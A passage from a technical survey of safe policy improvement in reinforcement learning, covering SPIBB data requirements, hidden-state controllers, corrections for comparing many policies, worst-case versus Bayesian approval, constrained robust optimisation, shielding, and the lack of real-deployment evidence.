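The limit is very loose. With 50 states, four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the values of two policies can differ by at most 40. Limiting the loss to 4, before subtracting the estimated gain, requires a threshold of about 14 million examples for each state-action pair. Researchers therefore choose much lower thresholds by hand, often between 3 and 1,000. At these thresholds, SPIBB is cautious and often works well, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing about the resulting policy.

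Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, reduce the data needed by using knowledge about which probabilities are equal. If a robot slips with the same probability on every cell of a grid, data from all cells can go into one estimate. They also rule out an action without any data if its best possible outcome is worse than what another action guarantees. Each technique made SPIBB about a hundred times as data-efficient in some of their test problems.

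Pooling the data lets one unlucky sample distort the estimate everywhere. In some problems, the worst few percent of datasets produced policies worse than the current one, and pooling made these losses larger. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced the effect in one problem. Engelen and colleagues point out that all losses stayed within the permitted limit. In Taxi, a standard problem about driving passengers to their destinations, this is very weak evidence of safety, because the limit was about 2,895, while a delivery in the usual version earns 20.

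In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) extend the idea to agents that keep collecting data and learn a model with neural networks. They prove that the policy improves steadily if each update stays close enough to the current policy. On 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or exceeded strong standard methods. This result supports small updates as a training method, but average game scores don't test whether an operator could rely on the guarantee for a particular update.

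### Safe improvement with hidden states

*Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) applies SPIBB to agents that can't see the state. The current policy is a finite-state controller, and the log records its memory node along with each observation. The method treats each node-observation pair as a state, estimates an MDP over these pairs from the log, and runs SPIBB on it. The new controller updates its memory as the current one does but may choose different actions.

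The theorem's exponential term depends on the number of observations instead of the number of states, because the next observation determines the next pair. For example, a controller with nine nodes and two observations has 18 pairs, but each action can lead from a pair to only two others.

The guarantee requires a node and an observation to together contain everything from the past that matters for the future. A machine operator who remembers only the latest alarm reading violates this condition. If the failure probability is 0.10 and the second reading is silent, the machine is faulty with probability 0.030 if the first reading was also silent, but 0.196 if it was an alarm. A model based on the latest reading would treat these two situations as the same, although running the machine earns 0.85 on average after two silent readings and only 0.02 after an alarm followed by a silent reading.

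Simão and colleagues tested SPIBB on Tiger, Maze and Voicemail, with 500 datasets for each setting. In Maze, the agent sees only the walls next to it. In Voicemail, it has to guess whether a user wants to keep a message. Ordinary learning from the log often produced policies worse than the current one. SPIBB was reliable in Maze, where two steps of memory come close to meeting the condition. No finite memory meets it in Tiger or Voicemail, but SPIBB still did well in many settings.

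SPIBB failed in Voicemail when the controller used only the latest observation. Even with large datasets and a higher threshold, the new policy was worse than the current one. The current policy chose some actions at random, which partly made up for its lack of memory. With enough data, SPIBB replaced it with a deterministic policy that lost this advantage. Remembering one more observation solved the problem. A planner with plenty of data for every pair could therefore still deploy a worse policy, because the planner can't tell from the counts whether the memory is sufficient.

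### Choosing the best of many policies

A lower bound that is valid for one policy can fail when a planner uses such bounds to pick the best of many. Suppose 100 policies are each worth slightly less than the required 2.0, and each has an independent 95 percent lower confidence bound, which has at most a 5 percent chance of being too high. If that chance is exactly 5 percent and every bound that is too high reaches 2.0, the probability that at least one policy passes because of estimation error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent, and the planner then deploys a policy that falls short of the requirement.

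This error doesn't arise if all the bounds come from one uncertainty set that contains the true model with 95 percent probability. Whenever the set contains the true model, the intervals of all policies are correct at once, so the planner can compare any number of policies. The error does affect methods that estimate each policy's value separately from data, and the smaller sets that Russel and Petrik tailor to one value function.

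One correction is to divide the permitted error among the policies. For 100 policies, each bound then needs 99.95 percent confidence. If the estimates are normally distributed, the safety margin grows from 1.64 to 3.29 standard errors. Another correction is to choose a policy with half of the data and compute its bound with the other half. Only one bound has to hold, so the margin stays at 1.64 standard errors, but the standard error is about 1.4 times as large because the bound uses only half of the data. The choice of policy also becomes less reliable.

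*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses such a split. The learned policy can abstain where it is unsure, and the method replaces each abstention with the baseline's action. The method then adopts the combined policy only if a lower bound certifies that it improves on the baseline. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the error rate stayed at or below 0.05.

In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) use all the data both to choose policies and to test them. Their method adds random noise to the selection, so that changing one person's data hardly affects which policies reach a shortlist. This limits how much the selection can exploit quirks of the data, so the test needs only a small correction for reusing it. With their settings, the correction lowers the permitted error from 0.10 to about 0.08, which the method divides among the shortlisted policies instead of all candidates.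 If no shortlisted policy passes, the method keeps the baseline.

They tested the new method on data from a randomised trial in which a technology company sent text messages to its users. There were 2,949 candidate policies, and the data reserved for testing covered about 13,000 people. A new policy had to increase user retention without raising message costs by more than half. The new method found acceptable policies up to four times as often as the other two corrections did. No policy it returned broke the requirements in the simulations, although the permitted error was 10 percent, which suggests its bounds were still cautious. Each user received a single decision, so the results don't show how well the method would work for policies that act over many steps.

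### Do worst-case bounds reject good policies?

Requiring the lower bound to meet a threshold can rule out a good policy. If the machine's true failure probability is 0.10, stopping for good is worth 2.305. But an operator who requires 2.2 and knows only that the probability is between 0.05 and 0.15 won't approve it, because the lower bound is below 2.2. The problem can be much worse with weaker data. Bruns-Smith considers the existing bounds for persistent hidden confounders too conservative for practical use, and suspects that new algorithms or different ways of limiting the confounding will be needed.

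Part of this caution is avoidable. Exact calculation, bounds on differences and shared limits on related errors can narrow the interval without assuming more than the planner knows. The remaining caution reflects models in which the policy fails, and the planner has to decide how much weight to give them.

A planner who accepts a prior can calculate how likely those models are. Suppose the operator starts with a uniform prior for p and observes 10 failures in 100 transitions. The 95 percent credible interval for p extends to about 0.175, where the policy is worth 2.02, so the worst-case rule doesn't approve it at a threshold of 2.2. But the policy has about a 75 percent chance of being worth at least 2.2. If the loss from a bad deployment is less than three times the gain from a good one, deploying the policy has a positive expected benefit.

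The objection is therefore strong when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. An operator could try the policy on a few machines, record the transitions and decide about the rest later. The objection is weaker when one failure could be catastrophic or nobody can defend a prior. Rejecting the new policy isn't automatically safe, because the current policy's value may be just as uncertain. In the machine example, continuing to ignore the alarm could have a value as low as 0.863.

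### Rare disasters and wrong rewards

A policy can have a high expected value and still cause disasters too often. CVaR measures the average of the worst outcomes, but the operator can also limit the probability of a specific event. Under the policy of stopping for good, the probability of ever running a faulty machine is 0.38p − 0.18p². This is 3.6 percent in the reference model and between 1.9 and 5.3 percent over the uncertainty set. If the operator allows at most 4 percent, they can't approve the policy, although its value is at least 2.114 in every model.

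Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, search for policies that satisfy such limits in the worst case. Each limit has its own worst model, which can differ from the worst model for the reward. They prove that the common method of turning the limits into penalties and adding them to the reward can fail when the model is uncertain, because even the best penalties may give a different optimal value from the original problem. Their algorithm therefore works on the limits directly. In tests on a grid and a mountain-car problem, it satisfied the limits in the worst case, while a similar method that did not account for model uncertainty could violate them.

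A new policy can be better than a dangerous one and still be dangerous, so safe policy improvement doesn't solve this problem by itself. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield, which restricts the actions the policy may use. They build an interval model from the log. For each state and action, they then calculate the worst-case probability of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state, assuming the safest possible actions afterwards. The shield allows an action only if this probability is high enough. The method requires knowing in advance which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

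Galesloot and colleagues ran each of their experiments 1,000 times. In a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, the average result of the worst 1 percent of runs with the shield was better than the overall average without it. In Frozen Lake, the shield made the agent so cautious when it had little data that it avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal.

The shield limits the risk of each action without counting risks the agent has already taken. Suppose an action has a 10 percent chance of disaster, the agent can stay safe afterwards, and the shield permits a risk of 20 percent. The agent may then take this action ten times in a row, for a total disaster probability of 65 percent. An operator who needs a limit for the whole task has to evaluate the final policy over that task. The guarantee also assumes that every state has at least one permitted action. If a state has none,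 the method uses the actions closest to the threshold.

A wrong reward function is harder to deal with, because every value interval takes the rewards as given. The machine policy meets a requirement of 2.0 if running a faulty machine costs 4 per period. With a failure probability of 0.15, the policy would miss the requirement if the real cost were above about 5.9, and at a cost of 10 it would be worth only 1.76. An operator who is unsure about the cost can include a range for it in the calculation. A range doesn't help if the reward leaves out something important, such as injuries to workers.

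### Evidence from real use

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations. Kraske and colleagues cite the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu and NASA's VIPER rover as motivation for their tolerance method but don't report applying it to either. Petrik and colleagues simulate the battery and the website. Simão and colleagues suggest applying their method to maintenance schedules and the protection of endangered species but test it only on standard problems.

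Cho and colleagues come closest to real use, because their data came from an actual trial. They drew repeated samples from these data and estimated how each selected policy would have performed. They don't report that the company later used any of the policies.

None of these papers documents a real decision to deploy a policy because its value interval met a requirement, though operators may have made such decisions without publishing them. To test whether the intervals work in practice, researchers would need records of the interval and the required value from before each deployment, and of the policy's measured performance afterwards. They would also need records of rejected policies, since successful deployments alone can't show how many good policies the bounds kept out of use.
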